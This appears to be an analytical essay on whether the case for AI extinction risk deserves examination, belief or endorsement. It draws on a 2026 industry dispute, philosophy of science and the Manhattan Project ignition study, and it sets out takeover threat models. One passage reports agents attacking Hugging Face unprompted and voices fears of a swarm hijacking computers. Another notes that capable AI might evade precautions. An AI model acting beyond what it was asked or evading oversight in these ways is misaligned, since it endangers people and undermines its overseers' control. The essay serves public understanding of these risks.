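# Whether to treat the case for AI extinction risk as reasonable when its premises are disputed

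## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The idea that machines might escape human control is about as old as computing. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) cites the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control. Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, gave a related warning less than a decade later. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

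The *extinction claim* is the claim that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of killing all humans. People who make it usually offer an argument, and well-informed people reject one or another step of that argument. A listener who cannot settle the technical questions still has to decide whether to spend time on the argument, whether believing it would be foolish, and how to talk about it to others.

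### The dispute of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years, most of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News) quotes him accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure showing that the thread had passed 150 million views two days later.

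Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, going by the time stamps on the posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He said Coxon was right about what people at the company believe, and he put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. Anthropic, he wrote, did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the ablest human minds. (Veiga's report, for the Associated Press, gives the 10% figure to Coxon. The posts show that it is Hubinger's.)

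Both men limited their claims. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) carried a follow-up post in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level.

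Other researchers joined in, some more firmly than others. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, said on the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction but found the current pace of development terrifying.

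On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. The prediction he dated was much narrower than extinction. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk backed the proposal, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

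Critics rejected the warning just as quickly. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, responded to Coxon's television interview in a post titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, called the arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. On 30 September a Los Angeles Times columnist, in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), told readers to watch the people who run AI systems instead.

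People within the AI industry disagree about extinction risk. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of BBC interviews, describes current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind who found the extinction talk exaggerated and short of evidence, and says some of them laughed.

Some of the quarrel is also between claims that do not conflict. Marcus denies in his headline that AI *is going to* kill all humans by 2030. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and puts the chance at, say, 15% over ten years would also bet against extinction by 2030. The Los Angeles Times column denies that AI is "poised" to extinguish humankind, and Coxon had said on CNN that today's models pose no such risk. These critics also think the chance over the coming years is far too small to deserve this much attention, and on that they do disagree with Hubinger. To see where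 the disagreement lies, one has to ask what probability each speaker has in mind and by what date.

### The argument in three sentences

Versions differ. The one behind most of the September warnings goes roughly like this:

> Companies are on course to build AI systems far more capable than humans, perhaps soon and with AI doing much of the work. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems will pursue the aims their developers intend. A system with other aims could have both a reason to remove the people in its way and the ability to do so. There is therefore a non-negligible chance that advanced AI will kill all humans.

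*Misalignment* usually means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips and which converts the Earth into paper-clip factories. It doesn't hate people, but they are in its way or are made of useful material, and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

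Informed people dispute every part of the case for AI extinction risk. For instance, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) holds that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. He still favours international cooperation on AI safety, because he expects people to use AI to hurt other people.

### One question or three?

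Veiga asks how reasonable the fears are and answers, "No one knows." This is a fair answer about likelihood. Veiga finds no expert consensus on how probable any of the scenarios is, and notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk of losing control "unusually ambiguous". But "reasonable" can mean several things, and some of them can be judged without knowing how probable the scenarios are.

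One question is whether the argument *deserves examination*, or whether someone who hears it may dismiss it without looking at its steps. Another is whether a careful person may *hold its conclusion*, that is, whether someone could examine the evidence honestly, without blundering, and come to believe the extinction claim. A third is whether a speaker, such as a teacher or journalist, may *present it as a reasonable view*, which depends partly on what the audience will think the speaker is vouching for.

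The answers can differ without contradiction, as they do in a blogger's reaction to Coxon in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. The blogger argues that AI researchers who call themselves under-10% or over-10% people have no framework for assigning such numbers, and so doesn't accept Hubinger's conclusion in the form Hubinger gives it. But the blogger still treats the argument as worth examining, saying that the warning shouldn't be laughed off and faulting critics of the AI industry who say "I don't buy it" by reflex because that response suits what they already assume. The blogger also passes the warning on to readers, with the doubts attached and a recommendation to read Marcus for a range of views.

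Coxon described executives and senior researchers who express fear in private but choose their words in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, those people accept the conclusion but have doubts about saying so in public.

Sceptics and believers both argue badly when they confuse whether the case for AI extinction risk deserves a hearing with whether it is correct. The topic can be worth discussing even if a sceptic shows that a 10% estimate of the risk is too high, and a believer who shows that it is worth discussing has not yet given anyone reason to agree.

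### Premises, validity and soundness

Some vocabulary from elementary logic helps here, and it is easiest to learn on an argument nobody is frightened of.

> The bakery closes on public holidays. Today is a public holiday. So the bakery is closed today.

The first two sentences are *premises*, the claims that someone relies on in arguing for something else. The last is the *conclusion*. The argument is *valid*, which means that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true, so the argument would still be valid if this bakery had never closed for a holiday. By contrast, the argument "The bakery closes on public holidays. The bakery is closed. So today is a public holiday" is invalid, because both premises could be true on a day that isn't a holiday, such as when the baker has flu.

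An argument is *sound* when it is valid and all its premises are true. Soundness is desirable because the conclusion of a sound argument must be true.

Suppose a neighbour objects because she read in the paper that the government has moved this year's holiday to Monday. "Today is a public holiday" is now a *contested premise*, meaning one that an informed person rejects or doubts for a stated reason. Her objection doesn't change the date of the holiday, and she may be right or may have read last year's paper. It is a reason to check the calendar, and perhaps to be less confident until then. It would be a mistake to treat the premise as false, or as equally likely to be true or false, merely because she disputes it.

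Suppose she is right and the holiday is on Monday. The argument is then unsound, but the bakery could still be closed today because the baker has flu. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and finding that the argument is unsound removes one reason for believing that conclusion.

The extinction argument illustrates each point. Franzen thinks a very powerful AI would value humanity, so the middle sentence is contested, but whether it is also false depends on whether he is right. Marcus writes that even if the machines are superintelligent and want to take over, someone still has to explain how this leads to the death of every last human, and that he has never seen it done well. Taken at face value, this is an objection to the argument's validity, because he is saying that the conclusion goes further than the premises. A defender can make the argument valid by adding the missing step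 as a premise ("a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead would have a real chance of managing it"), but then Marcus will contest that premise. Adding it is still worthwhile because it makes clear where they disagree.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Even if someone refuted the whole argument about misalignment, people might still use AI to design a pathogen. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have studied such a scenario, with humans in charge of the attack throughout, and thought that causing extinction this way would be very hard. But this is a separate route to extinction, so refuting the misalignment argument would not make it less likely.

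### Credence

Most people are unsure whether a premise is true. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence above 0.1 that AI will cause human extinction within ten years.

Credences show how much damage a doubtful premise does. Go back to the bakery, and say that one has a credence of 0.9 that it closes on public holidays and, after hearing the neighbour, 0.6 that today is one. If the bakery's policy and the date have nothing to do with each other, the credence that both premises are true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The argument is valid, so whenever both are true the bakery is closed. In the remaining 0.46 of cases it might be closed for some other reason, say one time in ten. Writing *A* for "all the premises are true" and *C* for the conclusion:

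P(C) = P(A) + P(C | not A) × (1 − P(A)) = 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.46 ≈ 0.59

The vertical bar means "given that". If the neighbour's objection is persuasive enough to lower the 0.6 to 0.2, the same calculation gives about 0.26, so her objection matters a great deal but does not bring the answer to zero.

People on both sides tend to overlook that someone can hold the extinction claim without being convinced of its premises, because the claim is only that the chance is non-negligible. Suppose someone splits the argument into three steps and, being undecided, gives each a credence of 0.5 on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. They arrive at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is above Hubinger's threshold. The same arithmetic can support a sceptic, since someone who finds six steps and is undecided about each arrives at about 0.016. The blogger's complaint about made-up numbers has force against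 the number of steps and the 0.5, because the multiplication doesn't justify either.

A credence also depends on what one expects people to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the choices of developers and governments determine the size of the risk. Someone who accepts this can still have a credence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of extinction at 0.15 if companies race and 0.02 if they slow down, and thinks a race has a probability of 0.6. The overall credence is then 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.098, or about 10%. Another person could agree with both conditional figures, feel sure that companies will slow down, and report 2%. The two disagree only about what companies will do, although they would appear to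 disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is.

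## Taking an argument seriously, accepting it and endorsing it

A person's credence in an argument's conclusion does not determine what they do with the argument. Of two people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, one might study the question for years, plan around it or warn the public about it, and the other might do none of these.

*Taking an argument seriously* means examining its strongest form on its merits and giving reasons if one rejects it. *Accepting* a claim means using it as a premise in one's own reasoning and decisions. The philosopher Catherine Elgin defines acceptance similarly, as Lichtenstein (2021) notes in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, but she limits it to cases where one aims to know or understand something. *Endorsing* a claim means vouching for it to others as true or probable.

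Suppose a medical journal asks a doctor to review a manuscript containing an argument that a common heart drug shortens lives. She spends two days on it, repairs a clumsy step to see whether the argument survives, and sends back four pages of comments. She has taken the argument seriously, but she still prescribes the drug because she hasn't accepted the conclusion. If she recommends publication, she endorses the quality of the work without taking a position on whether its conclusion is true.

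A safety engineer designing a chemical plant's cooling system assumes that the main pump will fail on the hottest day of the year. The design code requires this, and she may never have looked at the reasoning behind it. She accepts the claim, because she sizes the backup pump by it. But she thinks such a failure very unlikely, and she would mislead the plant's neighbours if she told them it would happen. Similarly, officials could plan the shutdown of a data centre on the assumption that the AI running there is hostile, while each of them privately doubts that it ever will be.

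A defence lawyer argues in court that her client was at home on the night of the burglary. Everyone there knows that arguing this is her job, and professional rules in most American states forbid her to tell the jury whether she personally thinks he is innocent, so she is presenting the claim without endorsing it. Suppose she then tells reporters that he is certainly innocent, although she has never examined the alibi closely and has advised him to put his affairs in order before he goes to prison. She has now endorsed a claim that she neither takes seriously nor accepts.

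A physicist might spend three years building an apparatus to look for a new force of nature that she thinks has about a 5% chance of existing. To design the experiment, she has to work out what the force would do if it were real, but she supposes that it is real only for that calculation. She leaves the force out when she works out whether the lift can carry her apparatus to the basement.

### Working on a theory that the evidence does not yet favour

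The physicist goes further than the referee because she is *pursuing* a theory, an activity that philosophers of science were slow to account for. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup 2017) recounts that in the 1940s and 1950s many of them thought philosophers had nothing interesting to say about which hypotheses a scientist should work on, and could only assess whether the evidence, once gathered, justified a hypothesis.

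A new theory starts out with few results. If scientists should work only on the theory that the evidence best supports, nobody should work on the new one, so nobody will gather the evidence that could support it, and scientists will keep the established theory by default.

*The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) describes the distinction Larry Laudan drew in 1977 between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it, rather than its rivals, "as if it were true". Scientists have to do this when, for example, they judge whether a drug is safe enough to give to volunteers in a trial. To pursue a theory is to work on it, and Laudan observed that scientists often choose to work on theories "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". This isn't irrational, because working on a theory doesn't commit anyone to believing it.

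Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote the philosopher Peter Achinstein on what it means to pursue a hypothesis. One states it as precisely as possible, relates it to other hypotheses, applies it to new areas, draws out its consequences and tests them. Achinstein expressly leaves out believing the hypothesis, or even believing that it is probable.

Laudan also proposed a test for each decision. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, and that it is always reasonable to pursue the one that is solving problems fastest. Duerr and Fischer think the second test is unreliable. Research on general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 and then revived. If a theory had to make fast progress to be worth pursuing, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing for those thirty years, which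 is hard to believe. A field can make slow progress because hardly anyone is working in it.

### What makes an idea worth the work

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist who died in 1914, suggested treating the choice of which hypotheses to investigate as a matter of economy. Hypotheses are plentiful, and checking even one is, he wrote, "so very costly in time, energy, and money". An inquirer should therefore ask what she stands to gain from investigating a hypothesis and what resources it will require.

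Nyrup turns this into a family of models from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. On his account, what makes a hypothesis worth pursuing is how much one can expect to learn by working on it, and whether the work is a good use of limited resources. The likelihood that the hypothesis is true counts, but it is only one consideration. Leaving out the refinements, Fischer describes models of this kind as having the following form:

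value of pursuing = (probability that the work yields the gain × size of the gain) − cost

The probability in the brackets is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, because learning that a hypothesis is false can be just as valuable as learning that it is true. Suppose one hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, and a week's calculation would almost certainly settle it. Another has a 60% chance, but nobody can think of an experiment to test it. The week is better spent on the first. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, from which physicists expected to learn a great deal whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

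Duerr and Fischer's own proposal, the *virtue-economic account*, fills in what the gains and costs are. The gains lie in the prospect that the idea, once developed, will have the qualities that scientists value in a theory:

- accuracy, or fit with the evidence
- unifying power, the ability to connect phenomena that had seemed unrelated
- explanatory power and depth
- consistency, or freedom from contradiction
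- internal coherence, meaning that its basic principles belong together
- external coherence, meaning that it fits with other established knowledge
- fertility, its capacity to produce new predictions and further ideas
- simplicity

Taking an idea seriously mostly requires mental effort. It requires less when the idea is simple, when it connects with established science, when it resembles something researchers already know how to handle, and when it comes with some plan for what to try next. Whoever weighs these considerations needs expertise and has to be impartial. Duerr and Fischer offer no common unit for adding them up, so they leave the weighing to judgement and expect competent people to disagree.

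Some of that disagreement will look like disagreement about what is true. Lichtenstein examines cases from sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology in which scientists seemed to be arguing about which theory was currently more successful. He concludes that many such disputes are more directly about which theory will do best later, or which questions matter most. Part of the September 2026 dispute fits this description. The Los Angeles Times columnist who told readers to watch the people who run AI systems was partly advising them where to direct their attention. Someone could agree with the columnist about the size of the extinction risk and still think too few people are studying it.

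### Committing to a theory without believing it

Will Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), imagines Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think that the moth's bright wing colours warn predators that it is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. Nobody has done the behavioural studies yet, and Ellie is more confident in the warning theory. But few people are working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up. She defends it in print against objections and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

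Fleisher thinks Ellie is behaving as an excellent researcher should, and he calls her attitude *endorsement*. The word is unfortunate here, because he does not mean vouching for a claim as true or probable. In his sense, a researcher endorses a theory within her field only if she meets seven conditions:

1. She is disposed to assert the theory or otherwise express commitment to it.
2. She takes herself to have an obligation to defend it.
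3. She uses it as a premise in her further reasoning.
4. She shapes her research programme partly around it.
5. Her commitment is resilient, so that she does not drop the theory at the first strong objection.
6. She regards it as a live option, meaning that she does not know it to be false.
7. Her aim in doing all this is to promote healthy inquiry.

The third condition is that the researcher accepts the theory, but only in her research. Fleisher contrasts endorsement with belief. He takes it as a basic assumption that nobody should believe a claim they think is more likely false than true, but a researcher may endorse, in his sense, a theory she thinks is probably wrong. Such researchers benefit inquiry because objections and contrary results are sometimes misleading, and somebody has to keep working on the theory long enough to find out. The sixth condition excludes an engineer who uses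 Newton's mechanics to build a bridge, because she accepts the theory for the job without hoping that it will turn out to be true.

In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher considers the objection that Ellie is insincere when she asserts a theory she doesn't believe. Fleisher replies that she isn't, because she is not deceiving anyone. In *Endorsement and assertion*, Fleisher (2019) also distinguishes between assertions that researchers make to advocate a theory and those they make to add to the stock of information on which a field relies.

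The defence works where the audience can tell advocacy from information, as other entomologists probably can. If Ellie told a television interviewer that the signalling theory was correct, most viewers would think she was reporting what the evidence supports, so she would be vouching for something she doubts. An AI researcher who spends her career on extinction scenarios but puts their probability at 3% is in much the same position. She can argue for the scenarios at a workshop without mentioning the 3%, but she needs to mention it to newspaper readers.

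### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, investigated whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Edward Teller raised the fear at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Air is mostly nitrogen. If an explosion made the air hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, heating the air around them and causing more fusion until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton.

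Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, checked Teller's calculation and found unjustified assumptions in it. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, he said of the danger, "I didn't believe it from the first minute". In a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer too once he was back from seeing Compton.

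At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem more fully. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report in 1946, the year after the first test.

The three physicists compared how fast a heated patch of air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. The fast-moving nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The air can ignite only if, at some temperature, it gains energy at least as fast as it loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In the most pessimistic version, they treated every collision between two nuclei as a reaction, even though electrical repulsion keeps most nuclei apart at lower temperatures.

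Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The margin shrank as the assumed temperature rose, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But only bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than any then under consideration, could have produced such a temperature. Even with a bomb that big, collisions between electrons and light would have drained off more energy, adding to the margin of safety.

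The three physicists were less firm at the end of their report than in its summary. The physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed. They also wanted further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

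It is hard to say how confident people were in July 1945, when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test. Bethe remembered being completely certain about the atmosphere and worrying instead that a component he had helped to design would fail. Wiescher and Langanke write that before the test ignition "could not be deemed impossible". Teller told his colleague Enrico Fermi in a letter that October that the risks had been greater at the first test, since the conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. (He was arguing at the time that a much larger bomb would be safe, so he had a motive for drawing the contrast.)

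Compton had not seen the calculations and went on worrying. Horgan reports that in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck said Compton had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Kent gives the figure from the same interview as three in a million, about nine times as high, and finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Probably nobody ever calculated the odds, and the 1946 report contains an energy balance rather than a probability.

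Bethe took Teller's argument seriously, although he never believed it. By Peirce's standard he was right to, because checking the argument took him little effort and was very likely to teach him something. Nobody had to accept that the air would burn in order to investigate whether it would. But whoever approved the test was relying on the premise that the air would *not* burn. Everyone's life depended on that premise, so it needed better support than one physicist's first impression, even Bethe's.

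*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, recommends the physicists' conduct as a model for the debate about AI. The commentator grants that AI, unlike the bomb, is software, spreads through open publication and belongs to private companies, but argues that the discipline of investigating a hypothesis one cannot yet rule out still applies to AI.

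The commentator is right about the discipline but leaves out the most important difference. Konopinski and his colleagues could exaggerate every unknown quantity and still reach a reassuring answer, because physics limited how bad each quantity could be. For example, two nuclei cannot react more often than they meet. No known equation sets a comparable limit on what an AI system more capable than its designers would do. Nobody can write down the worst aims it might have and show that some other quantity always outweighs them. A capable AI system might also act to get round a precaution, which air does not do.

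A sceptic who tells worried researchers to do the calculation, as the physicists did, is therefore asking for something nobody yet knows how to produce, and so is a worried researcher who demands a proof of safety. This doesn't show that the danger is large. But an honest investigation of AI risk could go on for years without an answer as clear as Bethe's, and people will have to make decisions in the meantime.

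### Gowers and the layers of argument

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medalist, joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in 2026 without being convinced that the danger from AI was large. Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced immediately after receiving his own Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, announced the institute that September and invited Gowers to join the panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman, but agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be and thought that the stakes called for more people to work on the question.

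Gowers adds that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct for a world of eight billion people, but it is an open question whether mathematicians could lower the probability by that much, and he presents the 0.1% figure only as a hypothetical.

He admits that he avoided the subject. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he would have to do something about it, and part of him did not want to find out. He had similarly avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he had heard that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. Plenty of people probably have a similar reason for not looking into AI risk, but that reason has no bearing on whether the argument is good.

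Gowers thinks of debates like this one as having layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that people think of first, the next holds the common rejoinders, the one above that holds the replies to the rejoinders, and so on. It disheartens him when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument even though anyone could find the established answer in seconds. He now thinks he was doing much the same about AI until recently. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the extinction claim. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone, and that it was far from clear that AI had any. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects this was partly because he had offered Yudkowsky little beyond the bottom layer.

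Objections and replies can build on each other. For example, one objection to the extinction claim is that AI systems don't want anything. A common reply is that a chess program has no feelings about winning but still takes its opponent's queen, so a system that reliably steers towards an outcome can do harm without wanting anything in the human sense. A critic can answer that programmers gave the chess program one narrow aim, and ask why a more general system would end up steering towards something disastrous. This objection is better than the first, and harder for a defender of the extinction claim to answer.

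Gowers asks people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons to recognise that those reasons have answers, and that they need to respond to those answers. This demand is fair but limited, because a reply can be worthless. Astrologers also have replies to the obvious objections, and a determined advocate can always add another layer. Gowers's comparison with climate change works because climate scientists' replies are good, and someone had to check that they were. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl even defends refusing to engage with some arguments in which one cannot find the flaw. Still, a person who rejects the extinction claim solely on the ground that machines have no desires hasn't yet dealt with the version that informed people hold.

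Gowers writes that he is emphatically not trying to persuade anyone of a particular position and is far too uncertain to do so. Without that statement, his joining the panel could easily look like an endorsement of the claim, since a famous name on an institute's website suggests approval.

### Do these criteria let in too much?

Laudan and his successors were writing about scientific theories, in fields where experiments eventually weed out the bad ones. The extinction argument is not that sort of theory. Duerr and Fischer say openly that researchers deciding what to pursue may rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be suspect as grounds for acceptance, and they recommend some lenience towards young ideas. A critic may suspect that almost anything, even astrology, would qualify for study under standards this relaxed.

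The complaint about science is easier to answer. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that, in general, it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals well enough. The thing pursued can be a theory, a technology, or a correlation such as the one between smoking and lung cancer. The goals can be practical as well as intellectual. An argument about risk fits this account because preventing a disaster is a practical goal.

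The complaint that the criteria are too lax has more force, but they do exclude some research. Šešelja and colleagues apply them to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which sounds very speculative. They write that the search is worth pursuing only if there is a method to guide it, some likelihood of success, and benefits that outweigh the possible dangers. Astrology does badly on such a test because it has had centuries of attention and another study would probably teach us little. Fleisher's sixth condition excludes more. He considers the worry that his account would let researchers take up climate change denial or racist pseudo-science, and answers that these are known to be false and so are not live options.

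That answer depends on agreement about what is known. A critic who thinks the extinction claim is known to be false will not regard it as a live option either. But most of the September critics took a weaker position. Marcus, for example, complained of a missing step. If he is right, trying to supply the step or showing that nobody can is the kind of work Achinstein meant by pursuit.

The criteria also give different results for different parts of the extinction argument. Researchers can train AI systems, put them in test situations and see whether they pursue aims that nobody gave them. This method would be informative whatever the result. Nobody has a comparable method for finding out whether a superintelligence would spare humanity. A sceptical funder could reasonably pay for the first kind of study and turn down the second.

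The criteria fit AI less well on the question of who should judge. Duerr and Fischer want evaluators who are expert and have no personal interest in the outcome. In AI, many of the people with the most relevant expertise work for the companies whose products are in question, and others have built careers on warning about those products. Evaluations by either group should get somewhat less weight, though it is hard to say how much less.

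Šešelja and colleagues also distinguish between what is worth pursuing for a community and for an individual. It may be reasonable for a society to have a few hundred people working on AI extinction risk and for nearly everyone else to leave it to them. A tax lawyer who reads about Coxon's resignation has no obligation to spend her weekends on the alignment problem. But if she tells her colleagues that the idea is silly, they can fairly ask which version of the argument she has looked at.

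## The extinction argument and where each premise is disputed

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote out the steps of the argument for AI catastrophe so that she could look for holes in them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, based her outline on countless conversations with people who worry about AI. (*X-risk* is short for existential risk, a term for human extinction and, in some philosophers' usage, for other permanent disasters on that scale.)

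Her outline has three conditional steps. If people build superhuman AI systems (somewhat more capable than the most capable human), any given system is likely to be goal-directed. If such systems are goal-directed, they will probably aim for outcomes about as bad, from a human point of view, as an empty universe. And if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it.

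The outline leaves open whether anybody will build these systems, and it ends in a bad future, which need not be one where everybody is dead. A ruler can be terrible without killing all of his subjects. A version that ends in extinction has to fill both gaps:

1. Companies are on course to build AI systems far more capable than humans.
2. Those systems will pursue goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with human survival.
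4. The systems will be able to overcome human resistance.
5. Nobody will change course in time.

If all five premises are true, everyone dies. The extinction claim requires only a non-negligible chance of that. (The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith attaches a probability to each step of his own version.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Grace's outline needs *most* superhuman systems to have bad goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares think one system would be enough, and they replace her "probably" with near certainty. Their main reason is that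 developers don't write aims into a modern AI system. Developers train the system until its behaviour looks right, and the aims it ends up with may be quite different from the ones they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a failed attempt would leave nobody alive to try again.

Neither the book's argument nor the institute's depends on the machines hating anyone. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how different organisations imagine AI's future, quotes the institute's view that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

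A claim this strong is easier to refute than a weaker one. Showing that a superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of leaving people alone would refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could accept that finding.

### Is intelligence one thing that can keep growing?

The support for the first premise comes mostly from the record of the past few years. In a recent dispute about it, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI on 20 September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the paper-clip maximiser.

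Alexander replied in an open letter of his own, taking Pinker's arguments in order. In the first, Pinker says that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to clever humans to a machine that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it still has to learn about the world by observation and experiment.

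Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 under any theory of intelligence, and that the process that produced the improvement is still running. He also complains that Pinker has been doubting further progress since GPT-2. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalled that in a 2022 email debate, Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus found, for example, that the models of the time couldn't add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do. Alexander also credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

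Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter.

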